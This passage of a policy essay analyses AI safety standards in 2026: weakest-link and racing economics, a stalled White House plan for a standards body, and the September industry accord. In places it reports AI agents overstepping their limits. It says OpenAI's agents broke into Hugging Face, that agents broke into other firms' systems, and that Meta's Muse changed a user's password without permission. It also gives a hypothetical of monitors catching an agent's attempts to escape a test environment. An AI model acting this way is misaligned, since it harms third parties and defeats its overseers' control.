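| All five reach 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 14.1% |

The more careful companies might lower their practices to the standard if customers and legislators treated every signatory as equally safe. Company A would then get credit for only a 2 despite operating at a 5. But a company may stay above the standard because it cares about safety for its own sake or sells to buyers who look more closely.

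The three willing companies can cut the risk by 4.7 percentage points without D or E, a little over a third of the reduction that all five could achieve by moving to 7. But the calculation assumes that D and E carry on as before.

### Is AI safety a weakest-link problem?

In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends mainly on the least careful participant. The usual example is a sea wall, where a flood comes in over the lowest stretch however high the rest is. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) contrasts this with cases where individual efforts add up and cases where only the best effort counts, as when several teams look for a cure and one finds it.

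In the worked example, the companies' efforts roughly add up. Each extra level lowers a company's accident risk by one percentage point, so it hardly matters which company improves. In a pure weakest-link problem, A, B and C would achieve nothing by moving to 7 while E stayed at 2.

In the Fortune article *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) argued that a coordinated slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link. Meta had just released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and Zuckerberg had again rejected slowing down together, which Forlini said could mean there was effectively no slowdown. Forlini also quoted an X user who thought that "one defection breaks the entire strategy" because everyone else then has to speed up.

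The argument is strongest when applied to how fast the most advanced AI improves. If three companies slow down and Meta doesn't, Meta can eventually overtake them, and the most capable model will then improve at Meta's pace. Meta was close enough to the leaders for this to matter. Its own benchmarks showed its new models ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's in areas such as coding and memory, and the testing firm Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. Until Meta or another outsider takes the lead, though, a slowdown by the leaders does delay more capable models.

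The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a particular company. If OpenAI had contained its agents better, they would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever Meta was doing at the time. A company that refuses to slow down may also still take precautions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says that the company trained the models to refuse harmful requests and protect private information, and released them under its own safety framework, though this is Meta's own account of its work.

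Deliberate misuse comes closest to a pure weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model with poor safeguards, and a thief needs only one badly protected set of weights. Much safety research is the opposite, because if one company finds a reliable way to detect deception in models, it can publish the method for everyone. It therefore makes sense to require wide membership in a standard for misuse safeguards, while wide membership matters less for accident prevention.

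Hirshleifer's main result was that people fall less far short of the ideal level of effort in weakest-link problems than when efforts add up. In a weakest-link problem, one person's neglect spoils the result for everybody, including that person, so nobody can rely on others to make up for their own laziness. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in experiments that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest when only the best effort counted.

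A shared standard works less well when the participants differ. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes a case in which each party matches the others' effort until further effort costs it more than it gains, so the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost determines how reliable the whole system is. Adding parties makes no difference if they are all identical, but it tends to lower reliability if their costs vary, because a newcomer may have an especially high cost of effort. AI developers differ a great deal in their beliefs, customers and position in the race, so the case with varying costs fits them better.

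Varian also found that strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage it causes however careful it was, does not generally produce the right amount of care in a weakest-link problem. A party that expects full compensation has little reason to protect itself. A better rule makes a party pay only if it took less than an agreed level of care. Zuckerberg counts on liability to keep laboratories careful, but on this analysis liability works best when somebody has already defined how much care is enough. A court or legislature could set that level well above what the least willing company would accept voluntarily.

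### What happens when competitors respond?

Suppose that D and E see the three leaders adopt a standard of 7 and drop all their own precautions to try to overtake them. D and E would then each have a 10% chance of an accident, and the total risk would be 26.1%, only 0.5 percentage points below the original 26.6% despite the leaders' sacrifice. If D and E also built more dangerous models in their hurry, so that each had more than about a 10.3% chance of an accident, the leaders' restraint would have increased the total risk.

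Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why a company might respond in this way. They accept that customers, liability and regulation all reward safety, and that a company certain to be first would invest in safety as far as those rewards justified it. But a company that might lose the race has a reason to invest less, even if the rewards are the same. Companies cooperate more easily when they trust each other, gain a lot from mutual restraint, lose a lot without it, risk little by being careful alone and gain little by cheating. A weak standard can build trust, but it hardly reduces the gain from cheating.

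Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modeled the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much speed to give up for safety. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The danger can increase with the number of teams and with their hostility to each other, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

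People playing a simplified race behave in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the two-player game, a safe choice advances a player by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the game lasts about nine rounds on average. Unsafe choices increase a player's risk of losing everything at the end. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

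This suggests the company furthest behind may be the most tempted to cut corners and the hardest to persuade to sign. But the experiment leaves out part of the real problem, because players who took risks endangered only their own winnings. A chief executive who believes an accident could kill everyone might be more cautious than the players, or might decide that caution is pointless if a rival will cause the accident anyway.

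Meta's agent Muse may be an example. According to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*, Meta had been holding Muse back over safety concerns when a rival agent from Instinct, a startup with 14 employees, began to gain popularity quickly. Three people who knew about an August meeting said that Zuckerberg then declared Muse ready despite the risks. In a recent test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta denies that pressure from Instinct affected the decision and points out that it had delayed Muse for months. If the account is right, Meta held back alone only until a competitor appeared. Thresholds like those in Anthropic's June framework would probably exempt a company as small as Instinct, so even a standard that all the large developers signed might not have removed the pressure.

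#### Does a shared catastrophe make companies cautious?

Economists who have modelled the race since 2025 disagree about whether the risk of a catastrophe would stop companies from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that competitors race however terrible the catastrophe would be. A catastrophe harms a company just as much if its rival causes it, so the harm doesn't affect whether the company is better off going first or second.

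Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a more encouraging result. They consider two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the best model gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, so each firm will race or hold back depending on which it expects the other to do.

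The two results differ mainly in whether a company's restraint can make a disaster less likely. Holding back reduces the risk a good deal if the rival also holds back, but not at all if the rival will take the same risk anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, even a standard without penalties could be valuable, because it could lead each firm to expect restraint from the other, and neither would then gain by breaking it. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms face the same danger and know how large it is, whereas Zuckerberg and Amodei clearly disagree about its size.

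Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. This is a good argument for letting evaluators see internal models. By contrast, *Racing to the Precipice* found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Teams in its model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react to each other is more realistic for this question, because real developers can respond month by month. Secrecy may also get worse as a race goes on, a concern that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises about the United States and China.

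#### How much does a common limit add?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect. In the model, three equal laboratories divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Each is trying to advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first to succeed has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

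Racing laboratories cover this distance in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan attributes the difference to how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Acting together, the three laboratories accept the delay if it reduces the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory acting alone requires a reduction of 8.3 points, about 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and worries about losing the prize.

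These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition to match an assumed racing speed. The ideal rule would also cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which no company has proposed. A milder rule that allowed at most a year's delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

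The results about partial measures are more useful for judging a weak standard. If every laboratory had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the laboratories would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, using part of the extra safety to go faster. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House accord, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

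Gan also contradicts the claim that everyone must accelerate when one company refuses to cooperate. If one laboratory slows down, its rivals may speed up or slow down, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps. In the main scenario, when one laboratory slows down a lot, the others partly follow. This restraint helps, but far less than a rule that binds all three laboratories. A voluntary promise to follow the ideal rule would collapse, since each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

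### The case for starting weak

A standard that changes nothing at first may still be worth having if companies can strengthen it later. Downs and colleagues describe how world trade rules developed this way. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. The new World Trade Organization reversed the rule in the 1990s, so a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

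The change took almost half a century, however, and some scholars credit the stronger system to pressure from the United States, which threatened or imposed retaliation in half of the cases it brought between 1974 and 1994. An AI standard might need a similar push from a government, large customers or insurers.

Unanimity can also protect a rule once it exists. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were imposed, any permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing their removal. Hovi and Sprinz conclude that the power to decide can pass from the most reluctant party to the most enthusiastic one. A voluntary AI standard lacks this protection if companies can simply leave. Unanimity would also let company E veto every attempt to raise the standard from 2 to 3. So if the first version is weak, its rules must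 let a majority tighten it and ensure that companies lose something if they leave.

A weak standard can also develop the expertise and routines that a strict one will need. Evaluators have to learn how a laboratory works, and laboratories have to learn how to give outsiders access without exposing their secrets. OpenAI's outside evaluations grew this way during the second half of 2026. Audits and incident reports would also show which precautions work and what they cost. If some are cheap, even a reluctant company may accept them. Downs and colleagues, who argue strongly for enforcement, concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement has.

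Even a weak standard can help by setting a floor. Without any standard, company E might respond to a difficult year by dropping from 2 to 0, which would raise the total risk from 26.6% to 28.2%. A standard of 2 prevents that if E keeps its promise under pressure. AI companies have a poor record of keeping such promises under pressure, as their weakened pledges to pause show.

A minimum standard is more reliable when violations are easy to detect and penalized heavily. Downs and colleagues describe how oil tankers for decades discharged several times the legal limit of oil at sea, where inspectors could rarely catch them. Compliance became almost complete after a new treaty required separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship without them, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. For AI, a rule that evaluators must have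 access to internal models is easier to check than a promise to develop those models responsibly.

The main danger of starting with a weak standard is that people may stop asking for a stronger one. Legislators can point to the signatures and turn to other business, and the pressure that follows a serious accident may fade before anyone revises the text. The danger depends largely on how long the stronger standard takes to arrive. Suppose that A, B and C could adopt a standard of 7 today, or could keep their present practices while all five companies sign a standard of 2, hoping to raise it to 7 later. Over five years, the chance of at least one accident is 71% if the three go ahead alone. If all five sign the weak standard, the chance is 66% if the increase to 7 takes two years and 75% if it takes four. The two approaches carry about the same risk if it takes three years, assuming the increase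 is certain to happen.

A weak start will therefore probably do more good than harm when companies learn quickly from it, a majority can revise it and the dangers are growing slowly. It will probably do more harm than good when each signatory can block changes, when it replaces a law that would otherwise have passed, or when models improve faster than the rules. Amodei's description of AI that speeds up its own development suggests that a weak start would do more harm than good. But A, B and C can move to 7 at once and also sign the standard of 2, provided that the weaker document doesn't prevent them from doing more or give them an excuse to stop.

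## How did access to the president affect the plan for a standards body?

In the summer of 2026, White House officials were drafting an order to create a standards body for AI. A reluctant company would probably have found such a body much harder to ignore than a document it could decline to sign. By the end of August the plan had stalled, and several news reports connect this to private conversations between President Trump and the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. Most of the sources for those reports are anonymous, and Trump also had his own reasons to refuse.

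### The order that Trump would not sign in May

Trump had already dropped one AI order after a telephone call. On 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), it cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto czar until March, had phoned the president that morning without telling the officials responsible for the order.

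Under the order, developers could ask the government whether a new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and could give officials access up to 90 days before release so that defenders could patch vulnerabilities. The leaked draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, although TNW's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) later described the order as a mandatory review that became voluntary. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?* reported that Sacks worried officials might one day make the review mandatory. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

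Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then urged Trump to reconsider, and on 2 June he signed a slimmer version. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that the access period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner called the order "watered-down" and that Bessent told him only the deadline for a cybersecurity clearinghouse had changed. Sacks's call delayed the order by less than two weeks and may have helped to weaken it, though companies had also pushed to cut the access period to 14 days.

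The Washington Post reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had made last-minute calls as well. Musk said Trump had spoken to him only after Trump declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Their denials are a reason to treat the similar reports in August with caution.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a draft order

Supporters of a standards body also had good access to the White House, mostly through its staff. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Wiles was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. Hassabis had published his own FINRA-like proposal three days earlier and was due in Washington the following week to lobby for it.

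The plan addressed a complaint from Anthropic and OpenAI, which considered the government's demands excessive. In June, the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. A standards body would at least give the companies rules they could read in advance. Bessent also wanted to protect banks from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

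On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic came to Washington to review a separate voluntary framework for testing models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the framework's details only with companies that might take part. Meta and Nvidia were therefore already helping to shape one federal review process while officials worked on a standards body that might have been stricter.

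In mid-August, senior officials previewed the standards body to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump and Zuckerberg spoke by phone in the week of 17 August. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that progress on the draft executive order had stalled by 28 August. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported, citing two people who had seen a draft, that it called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models.

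Politico reported the phone call in early September and added that the White House was still considering the plan. By mid-September, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Trump had not agreed to it.

### What did Zuckerberg ask for?

Politico published two accounts of the call, and Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, relayed them in detail. A senior White House official with direct knowledge of the conversation said that Zuckerberg told Trump he opposed the proposal. Another person said that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change his position, and asked only that anyone the White House appointed to the body share the president's approach to AI. This person also said that Trump had initiated the call. Meta declined to comment.

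The accounts are partly compatible, since Zuckerberg could have said that he disliked the plan and then asked for sympathetic appointees in case it went ahead. They conflict over whether he was trying to stop it. An official who wanted the body would have a reason to blame the call, and someone friendly to Meta would have a reason to play it down, but neither source is named, so readers cannot tell whether either had such a motive. Even if Trump made the call and invited Zuckerberg's opinion, Zuckerberg still had a private hearing that most interested parties never got.

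The Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times went further, saying that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each spoke to Trump and "successfully stalled the plan". They were reportedly worried about who would sit on the body, which fits the account that Zuckerberg asked about appointments. 李, summarising The Information's later reporting, attributes the stall to opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang but does not mention Musk.

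Musk's role is the least certain. In July he praised Hassabis's proposal, and in August Sacks said on his podcast that Musk supported a different kind of body with less government involvement. Musk may have liked the idea of shared standards but not the federal plan. He did not respond to Politico's questions.

| Claim | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|
| Bessent helped to develop a plan for a body under the SEC | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
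| Officials circulated a draft order | Two unnamed people who told The Information they had seen it |
| Zuckerberg told Trump he opposed the plan | One unnamed White House official, speaking to Politico |
| Zuckerberg asked only for light-touch appointees, and Trump placed the call | Another unnamed person, speaking to Politico |
| Huang and Musk also objected, and the three executives stalled the plan | Unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal |
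| Musk supports a body with less government involvement | Sacks, speaking publicly about Musk's opinion |

### Would Trump have agreed without the calls?

Trump did not need much persuading. One source told reporters in May that he "just hates regulation", and on 14 September he said that the only AI regulation America needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he called in to a live recording of Sacks's podcast, where Huang put him on speaker, and told the audience that AI would not take over the world. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said his aides had little success convincing him that AI has serious downsides.

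The effect of the August calls is harder to judge than that of the call in May. In May, Trump cancelled a planned ceremony within hours of hearing from Sacks. But no one has reported that he had accepted the standards body before he spoke to Zuckerberg in August, so the calls may only have confirmed what he already thought.

The plan faced other obstacles. Sacks opposed the body for his own reasons and had been telling Trump so. On the day of the Bloomberg report, China's Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Officials responded by working faster to give American companies clear rules, but Sacks blamed America's lost ground partly on the push for government approval of models. The industry was divided, and the supporters were surprisingly quiet. Altman and Microsoft's Nadella had praised Hassabis's proposal, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had posted favourably about the idea, but TNW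 reported that none of the largest AI companies had publicly endorsed the White House plan. Three chief executives objected to Trump privately, and the others made no comparable public demand for the body.

Yet the president could be persuaded. Bessent and Wiles had changed his mind in June without help from Zuckerberg, Huang or Musk. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives in his coalition had urged him to require testing of advanced models. If all the leading developers had asked for the body in August, he might well have signed a modest version of the plan. The calls probably removed that chance, even if they did not reverse a decision.

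### Sacks's alternative

Sacks proposed copying the Motion Picture Association, the trade body that runs America's voluntary film ratings, such as "PG-13" and "R", which tell audiences and parents what to expect. An administration official told Politico that the White House was considering both this model and the one based on FINRA, and that this one would involve less government. Sacks called the FINRA version "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving tests.

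He had good reason to worry that a government that controls access to the market could use that power badly. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, accept that a secret federal benchmark would let officials favour some companies over others. Anthropic and OpenAI had just complained about arbitrary treatment. The industry could also set up a voluntary association quickly, without waiting for the SEC or Congress.

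But rating a film is easier than testing an AI model. Raters can watch the whole film, and the studio will not change it soon afterwards. Testers see only a sample of what a model can do, and the developer may soon update the model. Ratings also work by informing the person who chooses the film. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, a label would not help the hospital, which never chose to use the agent.

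Sacks was open about the political purpose. On his podcast on 21 August, he said the film association had promoted standards that headed off harsher government action. By that measure, a ratings system could succeed as long as Congress did not regulate the industry, even if the system did very little to make models safer.

The two options differed more than TNW suggested when it argued that both were industry-run and that the White House was only debating how much self-regulation to allow. An AI body without a supervisor like the SEC would have to rely on publicity and its members' goodwill. SAFA would have no such supervisor, so in that respect it is closer to Sacks's model than to the FINRA-like body its founders wanted, although they intend it to do far more than attach labels.

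### How private access weakens a common standard

Supporters of the standards body needed Treasury, the chief of staff, the companies and finally the president to agree, so an opponent could stop the plan just by persuading the president not to act. Officials had been meeting almost daily to discuss AI risks, but one late conversation with the president could undo their work. Politico reported that such conversations have become an informal part of AI policymaking under Trump and have sometimes frustrated senior officials.

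A private call adds to the opponent's advantage because people outside it can't correct a weak argument, as they could with Zuckerberg's public essay. A public consultation would also have shown Trump which objections came from many companies and which from one.

In September, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Officials had a practical reason, since they had complained to executives that it was hard to agree on anything while the industry was split and its chief executives kept calling Trump. But the condition in effect gives every important company a veto, so a standard can go only as far as the least willing company will accept. Meta can now block a standard by withholding its agreement, without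 having to persuade Trump to reject it.

#### Appointments

A company can also weaken a body by influencing who runs it. If Zuckerberg asked only for light-touch appointees, that request may have been more significant than it sounds. A new AI regulator would have few settled rules, so its leaders would decide which models to test, how hard the tests should be and what to do about a bad result. Lenient leaders could choose easy tests without changing the founding document. The public would then see a regulator approving models, which might be worse than having no regulator if it made customers and legislators less watchful.

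Presidents normally appoint people who share their views, and Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk reportedly feared that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would otherwise dominate the body. The three companies' own candidates to run SAFA reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and their shortlist for its chair included David Friedberg, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks. They also considered Arati Prabhakar, who had been Biden's science adviser. Choosing people the White House trusts may be the best way to win its support later, but it also lets the administration's preferences shape a body it has no formal authority over.

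#### Moving the decision somewhere weaker

An executive can oppose a standards body without defending inaction by offering a milder alternative. Sacks's film association provided one in August. At the end of September, Trump announced the White House accord instead. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who had started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. On the day of the announcement, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

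The company that had reportedly objected to a supervised body thus helped create the later voluntary agreement. This does not prove that Zuckerberg planned the accord as a substitute. He had supported some cooperation with the government in his August essay, and supporters of the standards body also signed the accord. But the accord gave Trump less reason to return to the draft order.

#### A better outside option

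Access to the president changes what a company will accept, even if the company never uses it. In the earlier example, a company should accept a standard that costs it $200 million a year, because refusing would lose it $300 million of business. Now suppose that the standard comes from a new body, and that a call to the president has a 50% chance of stopping that body. If the call fails, the company can still join, so calling first costs it an average of $100 million a year. The sponsors can prevent the call only by offering terms that cost the company less than that. If the call has a 75% chance of success, the terms must cost less than $50 million. These numbers are invented, and the president may stop taking calls from an executive who asks for too many favours. But the example shows why sponsors might weaken a standard before anyone has objected to it.

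This also helps explain why the companies divided as they did. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that if a formal process were killed, the government would still intervene in AI, making demands through back channels without stable rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had met sudden demands of this kind in June, and without a standards body they faced more of them. Meta could expect to do reasonably well without one, especially if Zuckerberg could raise any problem with Trump directly.

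### The supporters' access and money

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had access to officials in Washington. White House officials regularly held calls with Altman and Anthropic executives, and Hassabis briefed officials about his proposal over the summer. Altman has repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna have given $25 million to Trump and his affiliated organisations. On the other side, Huang has given money for Trump's new White House ballroom, and Meta has made a similar pledge.

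The largest donation specified in the Wall Street Journal's report came from an executive at a company that wanted a standards body, and the plan still stalled, so donations alone do not explain the outcome. The Brockmans may have wanted other things from the administration or simply supported Trump, and a donor may be heard without getting what he wants. Huang and Zuckerberg also had an easier request, because they were asking a president who dislikes regulation not to regulate.

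Sacks also has a financial interest in AI through his venture firm, whose multibillion-dollar portfolio includes stakes in SpaceX and many AI startups. Some administration officials privately researched whether he could profit by blocking regulation. The government's ethics office had made the firm sell some of its AI holdings, but not all. None of this shows that he acted for profit, and he has argued against heavy regulation openly and at length.

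Trump's closeness to AI executives may eventually hurt him enough politically to limit their influence. By late November, he faced a backlash from voters who feared for their jobs and suspected politicians of giving insiders special deals, according to Mint's *The high political cost of Trump’s loyalty to Jensen Huang*.

### Do the supporters want rules that protect them?

According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told a House committee in mid-September that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture". He wanted more open models instead. He had helped develop the FINRA-like plan only two months earlier, so he presumably did not think an industry-funded regulator would inevitably serve the largest companies.

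Rules can protect leading companies by putting heavy costs on smaller rivals. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because Anthropic's June framework would exempt small developers. Open-weight developers have a better complaint. 李 reports that people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry and leave these developers with little say over the standards.

Rules can also protect leading companies from stricter rules, and the supporters' lobbying gives more cause for suspicion on this point. Gizmodo wrote in May that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for their preferred state laws while there was no federal oversight. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law the same week Altman met congressional leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains that the law would copy recent and pending state measures, including California's SB 53, New York's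 RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and stop the states from making their own rules. The law would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models.

OpenAI has a good argument for a single law, since a developer would struggle to follow fifty different ones. The proposal would extend the protections of a few states to the whole country, but it would also keep them at roughly their current level, and only Congress could then raise them. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, has since called for formal federal safety standards and a regulatory body. That would go further than copying state law.

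Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its public position. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to license any private evaluators and to have the power to block any model those evaluators found too risky. Under the leaked bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

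That is a high bar, because a court could easily find a model's danger serious but not imminent, particularly before anyone had used the model to do harm. Anthropic may have been trying to write something that a Congress reluctant to regulate would pass. A court hearing would also protect companies from a vindictive administration. But if the advocates were right that a stronger bill was already under discussion, the need to win votes does not fully explain the weaker terms.

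The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The revision matters because states have passed binding rules for frontier developers while Congress has not. A federal law could set a minimum and let states demand more. If it overrides state laws instead, a developer that dislikes a stricter standard will only have to stop it in Washington, where the largest companies have the best access.

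## What did the September 2026 White House accord require?

In the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September, each company promised to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of directors to supervise the work. The accord set no dates or penalties. "Super intelligence" in the title means all artificial intelligence, not just AI beyond human ability, because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the term that way.

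### How did the text come about?

The week before the signing, Mark Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which retells Semafor's reporting, they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, about principles the big companies could agree on before they next met Trump. He sent a draft to other executives before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped win their support.

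Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the story to Politico and described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. The evidence for this account is better than for Zuckerberg's August call with Trump, because Semafor's three sources and Politico's five broadly agree.

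The executives had about a week between the dinner and the signing, long enough to agree on principles but hardly long enough to agree on test thresholds. The short timeline may explain some of the accord's vagueness.

### Who signed it?

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Sam Altman was speaking at its developer conference that day.

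Many more executives attended the lunch than signed the accord. Hindustan Times lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data-analysis company Palantir. Eastern Eye adds Nikesh Arora of the security firm Palo Alto Networks and Hock Tan of the chipmaker Broadcom.

Most of the companies that didn't sign have no frontier models to control. Microsoft and Amazon do train models, but neither seems to have publicly explained why it didn't sign. Both had signed the Biden commitments and the European code, so they probably don't object to voluntary commitments in general. They may have stayed out because they see themselves mainly as sellers of other developers' models, but Nvidia signed even though it is further from the frontier than either.

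The accord doesn't make clear whether it covers sellers. It refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that far more companies deploy such models than train them.

### What do the four layers require?

#### Internal controls

Each company must have "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The clause, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. Each company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

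The controls apply during training, so they cover the period before release, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The promise about hacking is unusually strict because it covers what the models do rather than the company's procedures, and perhaps no developer can keep it perfectly.

The company decides what "robust" means and which test results are bad enough to act on. It doesn't have to stop training or hold a model back, whatever the results. The clause also doesn't mention using AI to automate AI research, although Amodei's case for a speed limit depends on that danger. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had already reported early signs that AI was speeding up its own development.

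The accord has no rule on incident reporting, so outsiders would probably learn that the controls had failed only after a model broke into someone's computers and the victim or the developer disclosed it.

#### An internal checking team

Each company must "empower" a team to make sure the controls work as intended and any problems get fixed. The company chooses the team's size, budget and place in the organisation. "Empower" could mean giving the team authority to halt a training run, or merely permission to write to the chief executive.

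On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If that is right, people at OpenAI noticed the danger but could not make the executives act. A team with no more authority than they had would apparently satisfy the accord.

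A company does not have to publish anything about its team. An outsider could confirm that the team had real power only if the company disclosed the team's remit or an auditor or employee described it.

#### An outside auditor or evaluator

Each company must have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore choose who checks it and what they look at. It could hire a consulting firm to review its procedures or a specialist laboratory to attack its models, and the two would produce very different kinds of evidence.

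The phrase "as intended" is the biggest weakness, because each company sets its own target. In a hypothetical example, one developer wants its monitoring to catch 95% of an agent's attempts to escape a test environment, and an auditor finds that it catches 90%. Another developer aims for 50% and catches 60%. The second developer passes and the first does not, although the first has much better monitoring. An auditor needs a common minimum to judge whether a company's target is high enough.

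Outsiders can check that an auditor exists if the company names one, but they have no right to see the findings. METR can publish what it learns at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to that separately.

#### An independent board committee

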